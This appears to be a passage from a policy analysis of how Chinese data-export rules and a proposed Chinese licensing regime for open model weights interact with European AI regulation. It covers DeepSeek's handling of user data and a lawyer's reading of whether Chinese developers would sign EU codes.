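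South Korea's privacy regulator had also objected to DeepSeek's sharing of users' prompts. But the CAC regulates data that leaves China, so DeepSeek could probably satisfy the CAC by keeping Chinese users' conversations in the country. That would not address the Berlin regulator's objection to storing local users' data in China.

A developer could meet both demands by running separate services, with Chinese data in China and European data in Europe. Separate services make it cheaper to confine a safeguard to one market, so Beijing's data rules may make European requirements less likely to spread to users in China.

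### One lawyer's reading of the EU codes

In Huxiu's legal commentary, Zhang Ying suggests that signing EU codes might provoke Beijing into restricting exports of open weights. This is Zhang's own interpretation, and the commentary does not quote any developer giving it as a reason for not signing.

The October proposal weakens the argument Zhang made in August. As the ministry describes them, the controls do not depend on whether a company has signed a foreign code, and open-source releases would get automatic licences. Zhang also warned that a company putting its model on a European cloud might need both an export licence and a review of the data it sends abroad. The ministry has since said that companies using their own clouds abroad could get automatic licences, which would ease the licensing problem but not the data review. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules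 could be stricter.

Zhang also gives Beijing a reason to help developers comply with European rules. If Europe stays open to Chinese models, Washington gains less from threatening to cut Europeans off from American ones. Chinese officials who accepted that argument might encourage developers to sign the EU codes, and a signature would then be evidence of Chinese policy as well as European influence.
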